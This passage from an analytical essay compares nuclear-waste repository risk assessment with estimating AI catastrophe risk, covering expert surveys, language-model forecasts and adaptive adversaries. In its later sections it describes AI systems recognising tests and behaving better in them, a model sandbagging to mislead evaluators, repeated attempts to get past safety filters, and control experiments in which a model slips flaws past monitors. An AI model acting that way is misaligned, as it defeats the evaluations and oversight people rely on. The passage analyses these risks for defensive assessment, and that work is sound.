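| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2100 | 0.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI | No deadline | 5% |

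The Delphi figures are means and the rest are medians.

### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of some questions, which let them measure the effect of wording. One group of 661 people estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the probability of AI causing the outcome in any way. Yet the median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Perhaps people found the outcome more plausible once they had a cause in mind.

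Wording had a bigger effect on forecasts of AI progress. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. For another group, asked about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. The form of the answer also mattered. On the question about tasks, people who named a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away.

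In the most extreme example that Grace and colleagues cite, from an earlier study, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were lower by a factor of almost a million when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. Most people rarely have to distinguish one chance in a thousand from one in a million, so they may use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

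Researchers can also misreport the question they asked. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the institute's panel, pointed out that panel members had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress, but the institute had reported their answers as probabilities. A person who expects 30% of the panel to choose a description may not think it has a 30% chance of being accurate.

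Even with a good question, the result depends on how the answers are combined. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high numbers. Regulators judged Yucca Mountain by the mean dose, and applying the same rule to the survey would give 16%.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi study's definition combines harms of very different sizes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) treats 100,000 deaths as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. At that rate, $100 billion corresponds to about 45,000 deaths, far fewer than a million. A Delphi expert could therefore give a risk a high probability of catastrophe while expecting mainly financial damage.

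Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some AI-related harms already cost more than that each year. They acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks above or below 10%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) left out the financial and intangible alternatives and reported a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions".

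The study also does not give a total. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If all the catastrophes happened in the same futures, the combined probability would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

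The LEAP question about 50 deaths or $100 billion has a much lower threshold, which a single airliner crash could meet. The panel put the chance of such an event by 2031 at 25%, or about 16% if that figure assumes the event happens at some point. The Delphi experts put the chance of one risk alone at 21.5% by 2030, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher and their financial threshold was the same. Part of the difference is because they could also count gradual and intangible harm. The rest suggests they were more worried about AI than the LEAP experts.

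### Who counts as an expert?

According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He wondered what "expert" meant if they could differ so much.

AI risk raises the same question of whom to ask. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, who, they point out, have no special skill at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues surveyed people who work on AI risk, who probably chose that work because they thought the risk was serious. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through other participants, 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues accept that their panel may be more concerned about AI risk than experts in general.

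Choosing a different group can change the answer tenfold or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, when asked almost the same question as Grace and colleagues used. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. The concerned group, all subject experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

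One way to choose experts more carefully is to ask specialists only about their own subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes how 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median expert's estimate as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI had several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

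The biologists only had to predict what certain AI abilities would mean in their own field, not how fast AI would improve. This seems a better use of expertise than asking AI researchers about extinction. A full assessment would need similar panels for other steps, such as how governments would respond to an outbreak. Someone would still have to combine the panels' answers, and no one is an expert on the whole chain of events.

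Old surveys may no longer represent even the people who took part. Of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In a newer survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The questions differed, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

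### How good have the forecasts been?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The participants had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and subject experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

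In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of later predictions with events and finds the same pattern. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

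Forecasts about mathematical research were even further off. A survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

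Forecasters do not always expect too little change. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a scenario of very rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress in the first year was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this figure to about 75%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output so far.

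Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in green technology. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million tonnes and the median subject expert 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about carbon capture. Their better record on AI may come partly from a habit of expecting rapid change in their own field.

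### Why accuracy about progress is not enough

People who predicted AI progress well are worth listening to about risk, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare. The LEAP experts estimate a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and a 5% chance if it is rapid.

Suppose, for simplicity, that these are the only two possibilities. A forecaster who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance would estimate the risk as

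0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%

If the forecaster then raises the chance of rapid progress to 80%, the estimate becomes 4.2%. Correcting a serious mistake about progress would therefore just over double the estimated risk. Even a switch from certainty of slow progress to certainty of rapid progress would multiply the estimate by only five. The estimates of the concerned and sceptical groups in the institute's study differed by a factor of about 170. The groups therefore probably disagreed mainly about what advanced AI would do and whether people could stop it, and benchmark scores provide little evidence on either question.

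The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. However, many of the questions were not about AI, and individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change. Accuracy on such questions may depend more on caution than on understanding. The result gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates, but it is too weak to show that forecasting skill is irrelevant.

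### Questions that could test the experts

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analysts can check. Jackson and colleagues identify the difficulty of getting well-calibrated expert estimates as an obstacle to AI risk models, so such a test would be useful. Most of the AI questions that researchers have checked so far concern benchmarks, but good seed questions would be more closely related to the harm being estimated.

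The LEAP survey asked experts to predict the losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI will report for 2026. The median expert predicted $25 billion with slow AI progress and $31 billion with rapid progress, compared with the nearly $21 billion reported for 2025. Analysts could score each expert's range when the FBI publishes the 2026 figure.

Other seed questions could cover the steps between a capability and a disaster. For example, how many days will companies take to fix a newly announced software flaw? What share of unauthorised actions by AI agents will a company's monitoring system catch next year? How long will a government take to respond to a serious AI incident? These questions would test whether experts understand defences and institutions as well as AI.

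Such questions still would not show how well experts estimate very small probabilities. Suppose one expert gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1% chance of happening within a year, and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The chance that none of the events happens is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) if the first expert is right and 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰) if the second is. A year with no events would therefore favour the second expert by only about 2.5 to 1, and few researchers could find 100 suitable, unrelated events.

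### Language models as substitute experts

Language models can answer far more questions than a human panel, at little cost. Murray and colleagues used one to simulate their cybersecurity experts, and other researchers have asked models directly about catastrophe. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 survey (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

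| | AI researchers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' answers varied a fifth as much as the researchers', measured by standard deviation. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, the models chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time.

This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text, which probably included the published results of the 2023 survey. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also train models in how to discuss such subjects. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgements and may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

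A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a large panel. If *n* judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the result is two. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it is only about ten. Kauk did not measure this correlation, and nobody can do so directly without knowing the true risk.

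More expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This may reflect better judgment, since expensive models tend to be more capable, but they may also have learned more of the literature on AI risk or been trained differently. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate as others, but with a higher upper limit.

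The Forecasting Research Institute takes a more careful approach with its Automated AI Risk Outlook, a public dashboard that combines forecasts from four leading models. In September 2026, the median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The LEAP experts had given 2% for 2050 and 5% for 2100.

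Two of the four models came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so the panel is less diverse than it looks. Both companies also have a commercial interest in how dangerous people think AI is.

The institute trusts such forecasts mainly because in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions. This is good evidence of general forecasting ability but weaker evidence of accuracy about AI risk, because human superforecasters were among the worst at predicting AI progress, and the benchmark cannot measure anyone's accuracy on catastrophes that have not happened. The best use of the models may be to ask them the same questions in the same words every month and see which developments change their answers.

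### What the volcano panel had to reason from

The experts who estimated the volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain disagreed about theory, but they could all start from a physical record of past eruptions. Disagreement between them made up about a third of the total variance in their estimates. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the variation in the LEAP forecasts, even though most of those forecasts were about events nearer in time and easier to measure than a catastrophe.

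Geologists could also use the absence of past intrusions at the site as evidence against the highest estimates, but a few years without an AI catastrophe are almost no evidence against high estimates of AI risk. Suppose an observer thinks the institute's concerned group and its sceptics are equally likely to be right, and that the risk stays constant until 2100. The concerned group's 20% then amounts to about a 1.4% chance of catastrophe in any five years. After five years without one, the observer should raise their confidence in the sceptics from 50% to 50.4%.

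Smaller AI incidents could eventually provide a partial record. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes occur partly from the frequency of small ones, because the two follow a regular pattern. Researchers could look for a similar pattern in the damage from AI incidents. It might hold for fraud or cyber attacks, which already happen at many scales. It is less likely to hold for loss of control, because a system that people can still shut down may provide little evidence about one that they cannot.

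## Can probabilities be given to people and AI systems that adapt?

Terrorists and criminals may change their plans when they learn how a target is defended. Risk analysts call someone who does this an adaptive adversary. An AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test creates a similar problem. Repository analysts generally leave deliberate attacks out of their assessments, but they have had to decide what to assume about people who might dig up the waste by accident.

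### Two ways to treat an accidental borehole

Swift explains that analysts typically make cautious assumptions about future people, for example that they will eventually forget the site is dangerous. Several countries also allow a higher dose, up to one millisievert a year, when the cause is human intrusion.

American regulators have dealt with accidental drilling in two ways. For WIPP in New Mexico, they told DOE to work out a drilling rate from past practice. DOE's *Consideration of Drilling Events in Performance Assessments* (2014) sets out the rule. Analysts count the deep boreholes that people have drilled over the past 100 years in the Delaware Basin, the oil and gas region around the site. They assume that drilling continues at the same rate for 10,000 years, at random times and places and with present-day methods. The basin covers 23,102 square kilometres and had 10,804 deep boreholes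 in 1996, so the first rate was

(10,804 / 23,102) × (10,000 / 100) ≈ 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years

In its 1996 application, DOE assumed that nobody would drill into the repository in the first 100 years, while guards protected it. For the next 600 years, it used a hundredth of the historical drilling rate because markers and records would warn people away. After that it used the full rate. According to *Feasibility and Risks of Human Intrusion in WIPP* (Tracy, 2019), this rate implied about five boreholes through the waste. If boreholes strike at random, the chance that none hits the waste is exp(−5), or 0.7%. DOE therefore argued that the boreholes would release too little radioactive material to break the limits.

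For Yucca Mountain, regulators specified a stylised scenario with a single borehole instead of a drilling rate. A National Academy of Sciences committee had recommended this approach in 1995, after concluding that nobody could make scientifically supportable predictions of how likely people were to break into a repository over such long periods. In the scenario, the driller goes through a waste container and down to the aquifer. DOE had to work out the earliest time at which a container would be so corroded that the driller would not notice hitting it, and assume that the drilling happened then.

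### A drilling rate that more than tripled

The rate for WIPP has risen with each new application. The first three figures below are from DOE's *Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2010), the fourth is from Tracy, and the last two are from a review by EPA (2025), which regulates the site.

| Assessment | Deep boreholes per square kilometre in 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1996 application | 46.8 |
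| 2004 application | 52.5 |
| 2009 application | 58.5 |
| 2014 application | 67.3 |
| 2019 application | 99.0 |
| EPA's 2025 review of two extra waste areas | 153.4 |

Part of the latest increase comes from a change in counting. DOE used to treat wells of unknown depth as shallow until it had the records, and EPA objected that this made the rate too low. Most of the rise is due to an oil boom. In its *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant Delaware Basin Monitoring Annual Report* (2024), DOE expects the rate to keep rising for many years, because each year adds many new wells to the 100-year count and removes only the few drilled a century earlier.

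Tracy, Dustin and Ewing (2016), in *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository*, argued that the 100-year average underestimated the risk. The official rate was then 67.3, but drilling between 2002 and 2012 gave 148. Tracy later added that a projection that had changed by about 40% in 18 years was a poor guide to the next 10,000 years. Later drilling supports this criticism. The same calculation applied to DOE's counts for 2013 and 2023 gives about 740, although the change in counting accounts for some of the increase.

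A rate of 740 is not a credible forecast either. It would mean a borehole in every 37-metre square of ground, with drilling continuing long after the oil had run out. The historical rate is a convention that regulators can check, and it could be too high or too low.

The rule about drilling methods is just as outdated. In 1996, DOE reported that oil companies in the basin did not often drill horizontally, because it cost more. In the year to August 2023, all 29 wells they completed near WIPP had horizontal sections.

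These errors have had little effect on whether WIPP complies, because a single borehole can do only limited damage. Most of the material in the more likely releases is waste that the drill cuts through or that erodes from the sides of the hole. The rules require total releases to have less than a one-in-ten chance of exceeding a limit and less than a one-in-1,000 chance of exceeding ten times that limit. DOE calculated that, at the rate of 99, the release with a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded was 0.06 times the limit, and the release with a one-in-1,000 chance was 0.54 times the limit. If releases grow in proportion to the number of boreholes, a rate of 153.4 would raise these figures to about 0.09 and 0.8, still far below the allowed values of 1 and 10.

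EPA also thought that DOE had underestimated how readily some of the waste dissolves in brine. It reran the model with the new drilling rate and its own assumptions about the chemistry, then approved the two extra waste areas (EPA 2025). In 2015, DOE staff quoted by Tracy wrote that more drilling would still leave "a continuing large margin". So far they have been right about compliance, although the critics were right about the forecast.

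### Four teams imagine the next 10,000 years

Before the EPA set the method, Sandia National Laboratories tried asking experts. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes how 16 specialists in the physical, social and political sciences visited the site, were trained to express their judgement as probabilities, and worked in four teams.

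Each team divided up the future differently. The Boston team started with ways of breaking into the repository and worked back to the kinds of society that might do so. The Southwest team asked who would control the area and whether technical knowledge would grow, decline or do each in turn. One Washington team based its scenarios on the use of natural resources, and the other combined different levels of resource prices, water supply and government control.

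Two of the teams estimated the probability of an intrusion during the 10,000 years, with figures from about 1% to 7%. The other two estimated the number of boreholes and expected 0.86 and 0.93 per square mile (about 0.35 per square kilometre) before drilling for resources stopped after 300 to 500 years.

Tracy's figure of five hits at a rate of 46.8 implies that the waste covers about 0.11 square kilometres. At the density these two teams expected, about 0.04 boreholes would hit the waste. All four teams therefore thought it unlikely that anyone would drill into the waste for resources, while EPA's rule implied that this would happen about five times. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, mainly because the teams expected drilling to stop and the rule assumes it never will.

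The number of deep boreholes in the basin rose by about one per square kilometre between 1996 and 2023, almost three times what the two teams expected in the first few centuries. This shows how much drilling can change within one generation. It is not a fair test of the teams' forecasts, which were about WIPP itself, where government control or knowledge of the waste might keep drillers away.

The teams' reasoning may be more useful than their numbers. They thought it unlikely that the United States would still control the site after 10,000 years. They could not say whether better technology would make intrusion more or less likely, since people might learn to explore without drilling but might also find new resources worth extracting. They also pointed out that people who remembered only that something was buried there might dig it up out of curiosity. Two of the teams suggested considering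 leaving the site unmarked, because markers might attract attention. A safeguard can therefore change the behaviour of the people it is supposed to protect, and a fixed drilling rate cannot represent that effect.

### Intruders who know what they want

The drillers in these assessments hit the waste by accident, but some people might look for it on purpose. In 2015, a DOE panel recommended burying 34 tonnes of plutonium from dismantled weapons at WIPP, which would almost triple the amount of plutonium there. According to Tracy, about six kilograms is enough for a bomb. Russian officials objected that the United States could dig the plutonium up again.

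Earlier studies concluded that other countries could detect such mining and so prevent it. Tracy points out that these studies assumed quarrying, blasting or tunnel boring, all of which are easy to observe. A government that wanted to recover the plutonium in secret would look for a method that is harder to detect. Analysts therefore can't use experience with ordinary mines to estimate the chance of detecting it.

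Researchers have argued about this problem most openly in work on terrorism. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment of the risk of bioterrorism. It used a large event tree whose branches included the choice of germ and target, and experts supplied the probabilities for the branches. The assessment therefore treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, like whether a pump starts.

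A National Academies committee rejected this approach in 2008, in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. The committee told the department to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who observe American defences and pursue their own objectives. It also advised against using the department's assessment for decisions until the faults were corrected.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended a role for PRA. Von Winterfeldt had also worked on the WIPP forecasts. They argued that a probability for a terrorist's choice expresses the defender's uncertainty and does not imply that terrorists choose at random. In their view, analysts can estimate this probability using a model of the terrorist's decision. They also thought that no single method would be enough.

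Gerald Brown and Tony Cox replied in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that even accurate expert estimates can mislead a defender, because attackers may have different information. As an invented example, suppose a building has ten doors, each with an independent 10% chance of being unlocked on any night. A burglar who tries one door at random gets in 10% of the time. A burglar who tests every handle gets in if any door is unlocked, which happens 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The defender's 10% estimate for each door is correct, but it understates the second burglar's chance of getting in.

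Event trees are still in use. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reports that the Department of Homeland Security uses them to assess the risk of nuclear terrorism. The National Nuclear Security Administration breaks the probability of an attack into acquiring nuclear material, processing it, building a weapon and using it. This shows which step is most uncertain, so the government can direct research or intelligence work there.

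The 2023 committee was more sympathetic to PRA than its predecessor, but it thought narrow questions were often easier to analyze than the overall risk. For example, analysts can test how often a sensor at a border crossing detects a given level of radiation, but they have much less evidence about whether a terrorist group will try to smuggle a weapon through that crossing. The committee also warned that further study can increase uncertainty, because it may reveal a failure mode nobody had considered.

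### Why the attacker's choice matters

The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose an attacker can take either of two routes, and an attack succeeds with probability 0.6 by route A and 0.4 by route B. The defender then strengthens route A, which cuts its success rate to 0.1.

| How attackers choose | Success rate before | Success rate after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
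| The better route each time | 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Always route A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |

An analyst who assumes that attackers choose a route at random concludes that the defence halves the risk. If attackers know the success rates, they switch to route B and the risk falls by only a third.

The last row shows what analysts would predict from past attacks. Before the change, well-informed attackers always used route A, so the records contain only attacks by that route. An analyst who expects this pattern to continue will predict an 83% reduction. That prediction would be right only if the attackers didn't find out about the new defence or couldn't switch routes. Defenders therefore have a reason to keep some defences secret, although secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the assessment.

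How attackers choose a route also affects where the defender should spend money. Defending route A lowered the success rate of attacks on it by 0.5. The defender could instead have divided the same improvement between the routes, lowering A by 0.35 and B by 0.15, which would leave both at 0.25. The two plans are equally good against attackers who choose at random, because the average success rate is 0.25 either way. If attackers choose the better route, however, dividing the improvement lowers their success rate to 0.25 instead of 0.4.

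### Attackers who use AI

The same reasoning applies to safeguards against AI misuse. Suppose route A is a leading company's AI model and route B is another developer's slightly weaker model, which has fewer safeguards. If the company improves its safeguards as in the example, attacks using its model succeed 83% less often. But if the attackers switch to the other model, their overall success rate falls by only a third. An assessment of only the company's model can miss this because the harm now involves the other developer's model.

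Attackers can also try again. Suppose testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts. At that rate, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). Real attempts are not independent. The chance could be lower, because some requests may never work and the company may close the attacker's account, or higher, because the attacker may learn from each refusal or read about a method that worked for someone else.

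Defenders adapt too. A bank that suffers a new kind of fraud will change its checks, and if every route becomes difficult enough, some criminals will give up. Adaptation therefore does not always raise the risk above a fixed model's estimate. In SaferAI's models of cyber attacks, defenders do not respond to AI, which probably makes the estimated harm too high.

Jackson and colleagues find that established methods for measuring cyber risk fit AI poorly for a related reason. These methods were designed around human attackers, whose characteristics were fairly stable. They do not represent an AI system as an attacker in its own right and cannot keep up with rapid changes in what AI can do.

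### AI systems that recognise a test

Developers test an AI system before release to estimate how often it will do something dangerous. This works only if the system behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use. In recent years, AI companies and independent testers have found that leading models can sometimes recognise a test. Some mention the test in their written reasoning, and some behave better when they recognise one. The effect varies between models and kinds of test, and researchers can't always tell whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

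A simple model shows how far this could mislead an assessment. Let *b* be the share of tasks on which a system does something dangerous when it does not suspect a test, and assume that it always behaves well when it does. Let *r* be the share of tests that it takes to be tests, and *s* the share of real tasks that it mistakes for tests. Then

rate in tests = (1 − r) × b

rate in real use = (1 − s) × b

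The following table uses an invented value of 1% for *b*.

| Share of tests it takes to be tests | Share of real tasks it mistakes for tests | Dangerous actions in tests | Dangerous actions in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 90% | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

In the second row, the tests make the system look ten times safer than it is. In the third, the system is just as suspicious during tests, but the results are accurate because it is equally suspicious during real work. The accuracy of the tests therefore depends on whether the system can distinguish them from real work. Developers can make tests and real work harder to tell apart by building tests from records of real use, or by checking a sample of real tasks after release.

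More tests of the same kind don't solve the problem. If a system does nothing dangerous in 3,000 tests, analysts can be 95% confident that its rate of dangerous behaviour in such tests is below about 0.1%. If it recognises 90% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, the limit for real use is ten times higher, at 1%. If it recognises every test, the results provide no limit for real use. To use the results in a risk model, analysts would have to estimate *r* and *s*, but they have no reliable way to measure either.

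This can happen even if an AI system has no plan to deceive anyone. Developers train models partly on tasks that resemble tests, so a model may have learned to behave well in that setting. The error in the estimate is the same whatever the cause, but a model that was deliberately hiding something would be more dangerous because it might also look for weaknesses in the safeguards.

Developers can make a test less informative by training a model that failed it until it passes. The model may stop the dangerous behaviour, or it may only learn to avoid it in situations that look like the test, and the improved score would be the same in both cases.

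### Modelling the adversary's choices

One response is to include the adversary's decisions in the calculation. In game theory, analysts specify what each side knows, wants and can do, and work out each side's best move given the other's. Classical game theory often assumes that both sides know a great deal about each other. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks set out in 2009, relaxes this assumption. Analysts take the defender's point of view, assign probabilities to the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs, and use these to calculate how likely each attack is.

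In the two-route example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 70% chance that attackers know the success rates and a 30% chance that they choose at random. The expected success rate before the improvement is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

Afterwards it is

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.355

The defence reduces the risk by 38%. This is a better estimate than either extreme if the 70% is sound, but the 70% is itself a judgement.

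The National Academies describe one attempt to check a model of adversaries. With help from the American and Philippine armies, researchers modeled the decisions of the Philippine government and an insurgent group on the island of Mindanao. They simulated three years of moves by both sides and compared the results with what had happened. One conflict over three years is limited evidence, but few models of adversaries have been compared with real events in this way.

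The committee expects adversarial risk analysis to work best with a few well-known opponents, such as a single hostile state, and less well with opportunistic terrorists. This suggests that, for AI, the method is better suited to the theft of a model by one of a handful of governments. Fraud involves many more attackers, but it happens often enough for companies to measure how criminals respond to new defences. Analysts have much less evidence for loss of control. They would have to assign probabilities to an AI system's goals, and they cannot yet reliably find out what those goals are, or whether "goals" is even the right word.

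### Scenarios without probabilities

Another response is to specify the event by rule, as was done for Yucca Mountain, so that nobody has to estimate how likely it is. For instance, a regulator could tell a developer to assume that an AI agent with a senior engineer's access spends a week trying to copy the model's weights to an outside computer. The developer would then have to show that its staff would notice and stop the agent in time.

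This approach lets analysts be honest about what nobody knows, and it lets a regulator compare developers on the same terms. But analysts cannot add the result to a total risk figure, so a developer could pass and still present a high risk.

A stylised scenario is also weaker against an adversary than against an accident. An attacker can find out which scenario the developer had to prepare for and do something else, whereas a driller looking for water is not trying to avoid the scenario in the regulations. A model may also have learned about the scenario from its training data. Regulators could reduce this problem by changing the details each time and keeping them confidential until the exercise is over.

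### Limiting the harm whatever the adversary does

Analysts can also assume the adversary will make the worst choice instead of trying to predict it. Kuhlman and colleagues describe a version of this for repositories, in which analysts show that the consequences of each scenario stay below a threshold instead of adding up scenarios by probability. In the two-route example, analysts would report a success rate of 0.4 after the defence, because the adversary can't do better by choosing either route.

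Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues applied this idea to AI systems in *AI Control* (2023). They assumed that a capable model was trying to slip hidden flaws into the code it wrote, and asked whether a weaker, trusted model and a limited amount of human checking could prevent it. A team of people played the model and looked for the best way to defeat the safeguards. The researchers did not need to know how likely the model was to behave like this in reality. It also matters less whether the model can tell it is being tested, because people supply the bad intentions. Researchers still need to know how capable the model is, and a model could mislead them by performing badly on purpose.

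Bounding works best where something outside the adversary's control limits the damage. Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend up to $10,000 a day and its accountants check the payments every three days. If the agent cannot change the spending limit or the records, it can waste at most $30,000 before someone notices, whatever its motives. The company can examine its own systems to verify the limit and the checks. The 2023 committee considered narrow questions of this kind easier to answer.

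Although WIPP's drilling forecast has been wrong by a factor of three or more, the repository similarly has a margin because each borehole can bring up only a little waste. This protection depends on what is in the repository, which is why Tracy and colleagues wanted a new assessment before DOE buried more plutonium there. A limit on the harm an AI agent can do likewise holds only until the company gives the agent more access.

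Assuming the worst can also produce an answer that doesn't help with decisions. If an AI system can write software, persuade people and reach thousands of other computers, it is hard to rule out a catastrophe. The developer can restrict the system's access enough to rule one out, but this makes the system less useful, and competitors may not do the same.

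## What if AI changes faster than it can be assessed?

A limit on an AI agent's access may be adequate for today's model but not for the one that replaces it a few months later. Repository analysts had much more time. In June 2008, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) applied to build a repository at Yucca Mountain after more than 25 years and tens of millions of hours of research. The rock, which is more than 11 million years old, hardly changed during that time.

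AI agents became much better at paid computer work in 13 months. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that people had already completed, mostly as freelancers, in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The projects had taken an average of 28.9 hours. The researchers gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the original. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

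Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%.

These scores do not measure danger, but an attack, like these projects, can require many hours of varied work on a computer. If analysts had spent those 13 months assessing the best agent of October 2025, then by the time they published their results, a newer agent could complete more than 16 times as many projects.

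### When past rates are a poor guide

Analysts who use a constant frequency assume that the conditions that produced past events will continue. Geologists can often defend this assumption. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Handling of Timescales in Assessing Post-closure Safety* (2004) explains that geologists reconstruct a site's history from evidence such as the age of its groundwater, and use that history to predict how the site will change.

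Repository developers also look for predictable sites. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009), many countries have found sites that they expect to stay stable for millions of years, because the geological record there goes back even further. AI analysts may have only a few months of experience with a model and want to estimate risk over the next ten years, during which companies will probably replace it many times.

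An invented example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose that the hazard in the first year is 0.001, meaning that analysts expect one catastrophe per 1,000 years at that rate. If the hazard then changes by a factor *g* every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is

P = 1 − exp[−λ₁(1 + g + g² + … + gᵀ⁻¹)]

where λ₁ is the hazard in the first year. With *g* = 1, this is the constant-frequency formula that repository analysts use for screening.

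| Change in the hazard each year | Expected catastrophes in year 10 | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
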